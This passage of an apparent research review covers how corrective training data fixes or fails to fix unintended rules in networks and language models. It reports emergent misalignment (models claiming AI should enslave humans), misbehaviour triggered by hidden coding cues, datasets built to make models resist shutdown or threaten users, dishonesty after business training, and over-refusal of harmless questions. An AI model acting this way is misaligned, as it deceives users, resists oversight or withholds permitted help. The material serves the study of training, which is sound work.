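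The rest of the 11,000 prompts also contributed to the error. Models rejected fewer true inventions when the researchers left out that whole dataset. A trainer who looked only at the questions about inventions would have missed this.

A trainer can teach a model to accept true inventions and reject false ones because the model can recognise the difference. An unwanted habit is harder to correct by adding data when the good and bad examples have the same kind of prompt. For example, Tülu 3 has a habit of closing answers with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that ends the answers to 93% of the two-part mathematics problems in its training data. Murray and colleagues trained models on various mixtures of answers with and without the phrase, and the models learned to use it with a probability that depended on the mixture. If a model copied the proportions exactly, a trainer with 100,000 answers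 that contain the phrase would need to add 900,000 without it to bring the rate down to 10%, so it would be much easier to delete the phrase from the existing answers.

In another test, the researchers placed example exchanges in the prompt before asking Tülu 3 about a true invention, without further training. Examples of accepting true inventions made the model less likely to reject this one, but so did unrelated examples and even examples of rejecting inventions. Ten examples of rejection reduced the error more than one example of acceptance did. Much of the benefit came from having any text before the question, perhaps because the original training prompts had none. Without the unrelated examples as a control, the researchers could easily have attributed the improvement to the content of the corrective ones.

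### Moving the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards instead of right answers. A critical example in this setting is a situation where the intended goal and the learned goal require different actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created such situations in CoinRun, a video game where the agent starts at the left of each level and earns its only reward by reaching a coin.

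In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They then trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced this further.

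Agents usually trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000. Not all of these would have contradicted the rule "run right", because an agent often hits the coin by accident while running right. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a program that moved right at random. If the rate was similar in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, fewer than 1% of the training levels penalised running right.

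In a replication, Shah and colleagues placed the coins at random within only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the trained agent could still find coins anywhere in a level.

Slight variation was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, making the region larger for each agent. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they kept relying on the corner location until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so it lost little reward by following the unintended rule. The 2% of CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin were a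 small share of training, but running right failed completely in some of them.

Training only on targeted examples can also make agents worse at ordinary ones. In a third game, agents earn a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Agents trained where keys are scarce learn to collect every key, and they still do so where there are twice as many keys as chests and half the keys are useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguished opening chests from collecting keys. Agents continued to do well on ordinary levels, where keys are scarce, unless every training level distinguished the two goals. In that case, they never saw an ordinary level during training and did worse on them.

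All of these agents trained on the mixed levels from the beginning, as Murray and colleagues' new models did on their altered data. The experiments show that a few critical examples can prevent an unintended rule. Correcting an established rule may take more examples, because those added late can have less effect, as Yang and Park found with networks learning facts about cities.

### Edits that are too narrow

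Earlier work on text had already found that critical examples can fail if they are too much alike. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people make small edits to film reviews to reverse their verdicts. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews or only on the edited ones did worse on the other set, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

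Joshi and He later found limits to this method in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). If editors change only some of the features that legitimately indicate the answer, a model can learn to ignore the others and even rely more on a spurious cue.

To see how this happens, suppose a small learner scores a film review as u·a + v·b, where a positive score means a good review. The value of a is 1 if the review contains "great", −1 if it contains "terrible" and 0 if it contains neither. The value of b is 1 if the plot "moves fast", −1 if it "drags" and 0 if the review doesn't mention the pace. The right answers are 1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one.

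In the original reviews, great films move fast and terrible films drag. A learner that starts with both weights at zero ends up at u = ½ for the verdict word and v = ½ for the pace, so it gives a review that only says the plot drags a score of −½, which is correctly negative. An editor then reverses each verdict by swapping only "great" and "terrible". In the combined data, fast and slow films are equally common in good and bad reviews, so the learner ends up at u = 1 and v = 0. It now gives the review about the dragging plot a score of 0 and can't classify it.

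More varied examples solve the problem. If the trainer adds reviews in which only the pace indicates the verdict, in the same proportion as the other kinds, the learner ends up at u = 1 and v = 1/3. The review about the dragging plot then gets a score of −1/3, and the learner still classifies all the edited reviews correctly.

### Letting AI agents look for the correction

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested corrections on a much larger scale. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to correct ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training a small open model on one graphics processor. The agents then saw the trained model's scores on three to five tests of the failure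 and tried to improve them. They were not allowed to use test questions as training data or to copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Anthropic, where some of the work took place, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents because they could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the 28 human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them.

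Most of this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Every method trained the model on new examples, and 74% of the 1,601 methods used text the model itself had written, but many methods also changed the training objective. About 56% used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers, and 28% taught the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. Methods for countering jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, combined fine-tuning with direct changes to the part of the model's internal activity that controls refusal.

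Chen and colleagues separated the effects of data and objective in one case, sycophancy in a model with 2 billion parameters, by repeating the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. The table shows the percentage of the gap to a perfect score that each search closed, overall and on two of the individual tests.

| What the agents could choose | Overall | Test of feedback | Test of social sycophancy |
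|---|---|---|---|
| Examples from public datasets, ordinary fine-tuning only | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Any examples, ordinary fine-tuning only | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Any examples, plus a term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any examples and any method | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

The researchers conclude that the objective matters more than the data, but the size of the difference depends partly on how they combine the tests. The overall score is a geometric mean, which stays low if any single test improves only slightly. On the two individual tests in the table, the unrestricted search scores about six times as high as the search limited to public data by geometric mean, but only 2.4 times as high by ordinary average. New data alone also closed about 40% of the gap on feedback. The comparison covers only one small model, with one search per row.

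In another experiment, changing only the training data achieved much more. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 datasets over about 60 hours. The best one, about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

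For comparison, the alignment stage of Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers. But the agent had an easier task, since its 2,400 examples only had to correct ten specified failures in a model that was already partly trained. The agent also chose the examples using the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score. The experiment had no control with 2,400 ordinary examples, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from targeting.

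Two further searches, on larger open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, show that a safety test can mislead when it lacks one kind of critical example, harmless requests. If all the test conversations are harmful, a model that refuses everything looks safe, because "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests" give the same answers. The researchers therefore rejected any method that made a model refuse more harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring method overall reached 48.0 but failed the check, while the best method that passed reached 21.6.

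### How many examples, and how varied?

Five observations were enough in the search problem, 50 pictures removed most of the dependence on the patch, and about 2,000 levels greatly reduced the CoinRun error. These results don't establish how many examples are needed in general, because that also depends on how long training continues and how much other data fits the unintended rule.

The animal and grass learner shows how dose and training time can substitute for each other. Suppose the learner starts with weights u = v = ½ and trains on pictures of cows, most of them in meadows and a few on bare roads. Each step uses the average gradient over all the pictures and a step size of 0.1. The learner's weight on grass falls from 0.5 to 0.005 after the following numbers of steps.

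| Share of pictures that show a cow on a road | Steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 250 |
| 10% | about 950 |
| 2% | about 4,600 |
| 0.2% | about 46,000 |
| 0% | never |

Any share above zero eventually leads to the same rule, but cutting the share to a tenth makes this take about ten times as long. This may partly explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun, where training ran for 200 million steps in the game, while ten pictures over five passes had only a modest effect on the patch rule. But unlike this learner, a large network can memorise a few exceptions.

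Adding more data of the same kind soon stops helping much. In the patch experiment, going from 10 to 50 pictures increased the advantage over the control by about 10 percentage points, and the next 150 pictures added only about 5. Chen and colleagues found that larger training sets did not improve their agents' scores. A trainer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from looking for a different kind of critical example than from collecting more of the same.

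Variety among training examples matters only in the situations where the unintended rule goes wrong. Thousands of different mazes did not correct the agent that went to the corner, because the cheese was near the corner in all of them. The patch experiment needed little variety because the counterexamples and test pictures all had the same patch in the same corner. It therefore can't show whether 50 pictures would correct the network's response to a patch of another size or in another place.

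The tests used to choose the data also need to be varied. When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to improve the score on a single test, the resulting methods did not generalise to other tests, but they did when the agents used several tests that measured the same failure in different ways. A trainer who chooses corrective data using a single test can end up with examples that correct only what that test detects.

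## Does a corrected network give up the wrong rule or learn an exception to it?

A network can answer all its corrective examples correctly without giving up its old rule. Suppose a picture classifier answers yes whenever there is grass. The trainer adds cows on roads, labelled "yes", and empty meadows, labelled "no", and all of those meadows happen to have a fence. After further training, the network gets every added picture right. At least three outcomes would explain this:

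- The network has replaced its rule. It answers by the animal and no longer detects grass.
- The network has kept its rule and learned an exception. It answers by the grass, except that a fence makes it answer no and a cow on a road makes it answer yes.
- The network still represents grass but no longer uses it. It answers by the animal, and its output ignores the part of the network that detects grass.

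| Test | Replaced | Kept with an exception | Represented but unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a road (in the corrective data) | yes | yes | yes |
| Empty meadow with a fence (in the corrective data) | no | no | no |
| Cow on a beach | yes | no | yes |
| Empty meadow without a fence | no | yes | no |
| Does the network's internal activity reveal grass? | no | yes | yes |

The cow on the beach and the unfenced meadow expose the exception. If the output ignores grass completely, no picture can show whether the network still represents it, so the trainer has to look inside the network or train it further to find out. If the output still depends slightly on grass, an extreme picture may reveal that. Suppose the network answers yes when a + 0.1·g is above 0.5, where g now measures how strongly the network detects grass. An ordinary empty meadow with g = 1 scores 0.1, but one with g = 6 scores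 0.6, so the network answers yes.

Real networks can also end up in between. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, counterexamples weakened the patch's influence on the network's answers but did not remove it.

### What a new last layer leaves in place

The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of features that earlier layers extract from the picture. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced the last layer of trained networks with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each subgroup. They did the same with language models that judge whether one sentence implies another (MultiNLI) or whether a comment is toxic (CivilComments). The table gives accuracy in percent.

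| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

A new last layer can only reweight existing features, so the networks must already have had useful features for the intended rule. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this even in a network whose training pictures showed every bird on its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it reached 94% on pictures with a plain grey background. General image pretraining may have supplied that network's bird features.

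They also trained networks without pretraining, on pictures with a digit in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched pictures. In two of three versions, a new classifier trained on the networks' internal features still identified the bottom half well. In the third, with cars and trucks in the bottom half, it did well only if 1% or 5% of the training pictures had mismatched halves.

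The intended feature can be too weak for training a new last layer to correct the network. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on data where the true rule is "yes if exactly one of two inputs is on", but a simpler cue also correlates with the answer. It proves that the cue competes with the true feature during training and eventually suppresses it. A new last layer would then have little of the true feature to use.

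Retraining the whole network can also change its behaviour more than retraining only the last layer. When shape and texture point to different objects, a standard image classifier classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by training a new last layer on pictures without the usual textures. A network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

Last-layer retraining cannot remove the features behind the old rule, because it doesn't change the layers that compute them. At best, it leaves them unused, and *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that it may not do even that. The paper used photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared beside 46% of the benign lesions in training and none of the malignant ones. Retraining the last layer raised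 accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of a picture individual units responded to. Some units that the new last layer relied on responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch, but to the patch in pictures with one. The last layer cannot separate the two cues within such a unit. This evidence comes from example heatmaps, which the researchers acknowledge may be inaccurate. But the retrained network also recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 85.8% of those without, which suggests that patches still affected its answers.

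Replacing a different layer may not solve the problem either. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found no single layer in image networks that was responsible for encoding the spurious cue or for losing the intended feature. Earlier layers contributed more to encoding the cue, and later layers more to losing the feature.

### How easily a suppressed rule returns

Fine-tuning can hide what a network has learned without removing it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) reports experiments on artificial tasks in which fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. It typically added a small transformation on top of them, which the paper calls a wrapper, that made the abilities seem to have changed. When a model was fine-tuned further on a task where a hidden ability was useful,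 the ability returned within a few gradient steps. The paper warns that a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper this way, even with training data that seem unrelated to safety.

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, tested whether corrected image networks could still use a spurious cue. They first trained probes, small classifiers that predict a cue from a network's internal activity. On CelebA, among people with the same hair colour, probes identified gender correctly 77.6% of the time in an uncorrected network and 77.4% of the time, on average, in corrected ones, so the corrections had removed almost none of this information.

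To test whether the last layer could still use the cue, Lu and Ji estimated the direction in the network's activity that separates men from women with the same hair colour. They then tripled each picture's deviation from the average in that direction and passed the result to the original last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA in percent.

| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
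| Trained on balanced data from the start | 80.6 | 77.9 |
| Ordinary training, then a new last layer | 81.7 | 57.2 |
| Corrected by shrinking the weights most involved in the link between hair colour and gender | 81.1 | 33.3 |

The three networks scored about equally well on the usual test, but the cue could easily regain its influence in two of them. Random directions had almost no effect.

The exact sizes of these drops are less reliable. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by an average of 32.2 points when the researchers tripled the deviation, but by only 4.2 points when they increased it by a quarter. Some of the published figures also contradict each other. On Waterbirds, they imply that the network with a new last layer misclassified 55.4% of birds on unusual backgrounds after the intervention, but its worst-group accuracy of 72.1% would allow at most 27.9%.

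A language model can pass tests after corrective training and still show the old behaviour in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which also makes models misbehave in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The resulting models could pass the standard tests, but even those trained on all 10,000 examples still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from coding.

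In another experiment, the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, with insecure code making up 20%. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a standing instruction asked for the answer as a Python string. Ordinary chat examples are consistent with a rule such as "behave well unless the prompt looks like a coding task", so adding more of them does little to contradict it. The most important examples would pair prompts that look like coding tasks with harmless answers. More generally, training against a hidden conditional behaviour has sometimes failed to remove it.

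Rewarding correct answers may not remove a wrong rule either. For example, LaTeX in a mathematics question prompts Tülu 3 to use sympy and invent its output. Murray and colleagues tested versions of the model saved at different stages of training and were surprised to find that it still did this after the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

The reason the model invents output isn't established, but it may be that the reward depends on the final answer and not on how the model reached it. If the model were right 70% of the time with invented output and 75% of the time when it worked through the steps, the average reward would differ by only 0.05. Each correct guess would also reinforce the habit of inventing output.

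### Removing the examples that taught the rule

A trainer who knows which examples taught a rule could try to undo their effect instead of adding counterexamples. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Let D be the training data, S the examples the trainer has identified, and S_full all the examples in D that show the unwanted behaviour.

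- Untraining aims for a network like one trained on D without S.
- Unlearning aims for a network like one trained on D without S_full.

In both cases, "like" means that the method should produce the same range of networks as retraining with different random seeds. Retraining from scratch on the right examples would achieve either goal, but it takes a lot of compute, so most methods adjust the existing network to approximate the result.

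Even perfect untraining can leave an unintended rule unchanged. Suppose 1,000 pictures of cows in meadows taught a network to identify cows by the grass, and the trainer has found 100 of those pictures. Perfectly untraining the 100 would produce a network like one trained on the other 900, which would probably learn the same rule. Untraining has a clear effect on isolated examples, such as a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A network will normally call that picture a chair only if it trained on it. Triantafillou and colleagues cite tests by Goel and colleagues (2024) in which untraining methods failed badly when the trainer had found only some of the corrupted data.

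If S contains every example of the behaviour, the two goals are the same. But finding all the examples doesn't help if they also teach the intended rule. In the picture problem, every picture of a cow in a meadow supports both "grass" and "animal". Without them, only pictures of empty car parks remain, and the network could learn to answer no to everything.

Murray and colleagues found several conversations in Tülu 3's training data in which the assistant refuses to give technical details of the iPhone 13. These were apparently meant to teach the model to withhold confidential information, but it also learned to refuse harmless questions about the phone. Deleting the conversations would remove the intended lesson too, while adding ordinary questions about the iPhone 13 with helpful answers would contradict only the unintended rule.

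### Testing a corrected network

A trainer should first test the network on new kinds of critical examples. If the corrective pictures showed cows on roads, the tests could show cows on beaches, in snow and indoors. Failures show that the network still hasn't learned the intended rule. Passing is evidence of a low failure rate only on the kinds of input tested. A network with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests, so one with a failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300.

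A low failure rate on one kind of input may not carry over to another. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Rephrasing shows whether the result depends on wording. In Murray and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 never rejected the sum 2 + 5 = 7 when the question was "Is (2+5)=7?", so a tester who used brackets would have missed the problem. The tester should also vary any text before the question, since almost any such text made Tülu 3 less likely to reject true inventions. But rephrasing will not expose an exception that depends on content, such as the fence, if every version keeps that content.

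Testing cues together can reveal weak influences that add up. Suppose a network answers yes when a + 0.3·g + 0.3·s is above 0.5, where s is 1 if the sky is blue. An empty meadow under a grey sky and an empty car park under a blue sky both score 0.3, so the network correctly answers no. An empty meadow under a blue sky scores 0.6, so the network wrongly answers yes. A tester can't try every combination when there are many cues, and won't include a cue that nobody suspects.

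Probes can help determine whether a network still represents a cue such as grass. If a probe finds grass, that doesn't show that the output depends on it, since a network that has only ever followed the intended rule may also detect grass. If the probe doesn't find grass, the network may still represent it in a form the probe can't read, because most probes look only for a direction in the network's activity.

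Lu and Ji amplified a cue to test whether the last layer could still use it, but this test requires an accurate direction for the cue in the network's activity. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) added known artefacts such as timestamps to pictures and measured how the network's activity changed. The directions found by common probes matched this change by less than 60%, where 100% means the same direction. A method based on the correlation between each unit's activity and the presence of the artefact matched it by more than 90%. The probes did worse because the direction that best separates two groups doesn't necessarily point from one to the other. Amplifying the wrong direction could leave the answers unchanged even if the network still uses the cue. Lu and Ji also note that a cue their test fails to restore might return under a different intervention.

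The last test is to train a copy of the network on the old rule and count how many steps it takes to relearn it. This can detect whether the feature behind the old rule is still there, as in the earlier learner with the score w₁·w₂·a + w₃·w₄·g. Suppose networks C and D both have w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₄ = 0, so they score every picture by the animal alone. Network C has w₃ = 1, so its grass feature is intact but disconnected, while network D has w₃ = 0.01, so its grass feature has almost disappeared. If both are trained on empty meadows with a target of 1 and a step size of 0.1, network C's score for an empty meadow passes 0.5 after 6 steps, and network D's after 56.

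A network that never held the old rule may also learn it quickly, because pretraining may have given it a good grass feature. Fast relearning therefore doesn't prove that the rule survived in the corrected network, and the tester should give both networks the same training and compare them. If the corrected network learns the rule much faster, it has probably kept something from its earlier training. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the rule is gone, since other examples or a larger step size might bring it back sooner.

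## When does corrective data teach a new unintended rule?

Besides the point its author meant to make, a corrective example has a tone, a format and an implied relationship between user and assistant. If one of these stays the same throughout a dataset, a network can learn it along with the correction or instead of it. For instance, Tülu 3 was trained on data meant to teach it to challenge false claims, and it learned to reject true ones.

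Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) built a case of this in which every training answer was correct. They fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some, the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always right, so the assistant always agreed. These data fit both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". The dataset had no critical examples, such as a user claiming that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 4.

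The model got better at these problems and at calculating remainders, which did not appear in the data. It also confirmed more false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only claims about which the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the increase.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Training can also affect behavior much further from the subject of the data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code. Each answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw, and the requests didn't mention security. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

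The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as claiming that AI systems should enslave humans. A language model judged 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a selected set of questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, to be misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50% for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker fine-tuned models. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

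They compared these models with three controls:

- models that they trained in much the same way on secure code
- models that they trained to comply with harmful requests
- models that they trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class

None of the controls showed similar misbehaviour. The third control is the most informative because only the requests differed, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the intention behind the answers. Supplying flawed code looks malicious if the assistant doesn't mention the flaws, but helpful if the code is for a lesson.

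Number sequences can also carry such a signal. The same researchers had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, then trained new models on the 14,927 results without that instruction. These models also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A trainer could delete these, but that may not be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers generated sequences with a misaligned GPT-4.1 and discarded any that contained a number on a list of numbers with negative associations. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

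### Why training on one subject changes answers on another

A small calculation shows how an effect can spread from one subject to others. Let a model's score for giving a harmful answer on subject t be 3p + q_t, where all subjects share the weight p and only subject t uses q_t. The factor 3 represents a shared feature that pretraining has made strong. All weights start at zero, and training on insecure code pushes the score on coding questions toward 1.

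Gradient descent changes p three times as much as q_code, the weight for code, because p has three times the effect on the score. Training ends at p = 0.3 and q_code = 0.1. The score for medicine has risen from 0 to 0.9, although the data included no examples about medicine.

Researchers have found features in real models that behave somewhat like p. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a network's internal activity into many features, to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Several of the features that changed corresponded to misaligned personas, and a "toxic persona" feature had the most control over emergent misalignment.

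In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and had weakened some related to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting single features could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models had already learned the features in pretraining, and that fine-tuning made them more active.

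The real mechanism involves more than one shared weight. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened could also re-align a model. Many of the features that re-aligned it best could misalign the original model only to a limited extent when weakened. Emergent misalignment doesn't require safety training, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which had received only pretraining.

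### Side effects that readers of the data miss

A trainer could remove an unwanted signal before training if it were visible in the data. Ye and colleagues set out to produce datasets in which it is not. They defined three criteria:

- **Elicitation:** fine-tuning on the dataset makes a model show a chosen behaviour more often. A language model scores each answer at 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, and the average has to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model.
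- **Naturalness:** the dataset reads like ordinary training data. A language model compares datasets in pairs, and the results give each one a rating like a chess player's.
- **Surprisingness:** someone who reads the dataset would not expect the behaviour. In one version, three language models each choose a behaviour from a list, and the score is the fraction that choose wrongly. In another, a single model makes four guesses, and the score is lower the closer its best guess comes.

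The easiest way to elicit a behaviour is to put examples of it in the data, but that makes the data less natural and the effect easier to predict. The researchers therefore had to search for suitable data.

In the first stage, four methods produced datasets of about 150 prompts and answers. One kept a population of short dataset descriptions, had a language model write datasets from them, and made small edits to the descriptions that worked best. Another used dataset policy gradient to rewrite the answers in real training data. The other two used a model instructed to show the behaviour. In one, this model wrote new answers, and a filter removed any that hinted at the behaviour. In the other, the researchers kept existing answers that the instructions made the model more likely to give. They tested the datasets by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on them and having a cheap model judge the fine-tuned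 model's answers.

Because a long search can find datasets that exploit a judge's mistakes, stronger models that had played no part in the search scored the candidates again in the second stage. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the chosen behaviour. They cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. All three models in the multiple-choice test failed to pick the behaviour for 20% of the collection.

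The second stage rescored the same stored answers, so it could detect when the judge had been too lenient but not when a training run had shown the behaviour by luck. Some datasets did lose their effect when the researchers repeated the training, but chance can't explain most of the collection. The researchers also trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. That share was 53% for datasets whose effect none of the three models had predicted, and 84% for those whose effect they had predicted.

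Ye and colleagues also asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each participant read examples from a dataset and chose one of the eight behaviours. The results exclude four people who failed an attention check. GPT-5.6 Sol made predictions for the same datasets.

| Predictor | Chose any behaviour the dataset induces | Chose the behaviour the search aimed for |
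|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The study originally counted only the behaviour that the search had aimed for. Ye and colleagues changed the scoring after they discovered that most datasets induce several behaviours, and the first column uses the new scoring. Since 67% of the 64 datasets make a model more likely to resist shutdown, someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% in this column, slightly more than the researchers. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score there also came from this answer, so the second column is better evidence that the model could tell the datasets apart.

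The 6,575 datasets show that surprising side effects are easy to produce deliberately, but not how often ordinary corrective data have them, because every dataset came from a search for such effects. The behaviours also often appeared at modest rates, and the tests covered only single replies from fairly small models. All the scores depend on language models as judges, although the researchers' own judgments broadly followed the same pattern. Still, 150 examples were enough to produce these effects, which should worry trainers because many corrective datasets are at least that large.

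### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Ye and colleagues cite a case from a commercial model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave the previous model, Opus 4.7, training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic later found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped the training for Opus 4.8.

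The removal hurt performance on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the next-highest setting, the balances were $7,971 and $5,787. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals, but did not misbehave in the simulation as Opus 4.7 had.

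This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since the two models differ in many other ways. Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a dataset, while Anthropic mentions only training and doesn't quantify its contribution or explain how it might have led to dishonesty. A model that practises bargaining with untrustworthy agents may learn that misleading others works, and then mislead users too. When it published the card, Anthropic was working on new training to restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

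### Stopping early

Betley and colleagues concluded that stopping training early would not be a simple way to avoid a side effect. They measured a 32-billion-parameter coding model every ten training steps. Versions trained on secure and insecure code began to differ clearly in alignment after about 40 steps. They differed on the coding task before that, but performance on the task kept improving afterwards.

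*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about stopping training early. In its main example, a model trained on insecure code could already do the task at step 8 and was still aligned, but by step 40 it was misaligned. In some other cases, the trainer had to stop at 75% to 87% of the full progress on the task to avoid misalignment. The two papers may disagree mainly about how much of that progress a trainer can accept losing. Either way, the trainer can choose a stopping point only by testing for the side effect during training, which requires knowing what to test for.

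### Mixing in good examples, or penalising change

Another remedy is to add examples of good behaviour to the training data. In the calculation above, suppose the trainer adds harmless answers about cooking, with a target score of 0, to the insecure code. After training, the scores are 1 for code, 0 for cooking and 0.47 for medicine, so the learner has partly treated cooking as an exception. If the trainer adds harmless answers on five subjects instead of one, the score for medicine falls to 0.16.

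Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods of this kind. Their main test measured whether the effects of training can be confined to one subject. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on every other subject. They limited themselves to about 300 examples of good behaviour, which they call alignment data. In the test with greatest common divisors, the alignment data showed an assistant rejecting false claims about capital cities.

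Models trained with alignment data mixed into the training data learned to behave well on examples like those in the alignment data, but still misbehaved elsewhere. Giving the alignment data enough extra weight to prevent this made the models worse at the task they were supposed to learn.

A penalty on divergence from the original model did better. The training loss becomes

task loss + β · average over x in A of KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x))

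where A is the alignment data, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities, p gives those of the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in one standard form is

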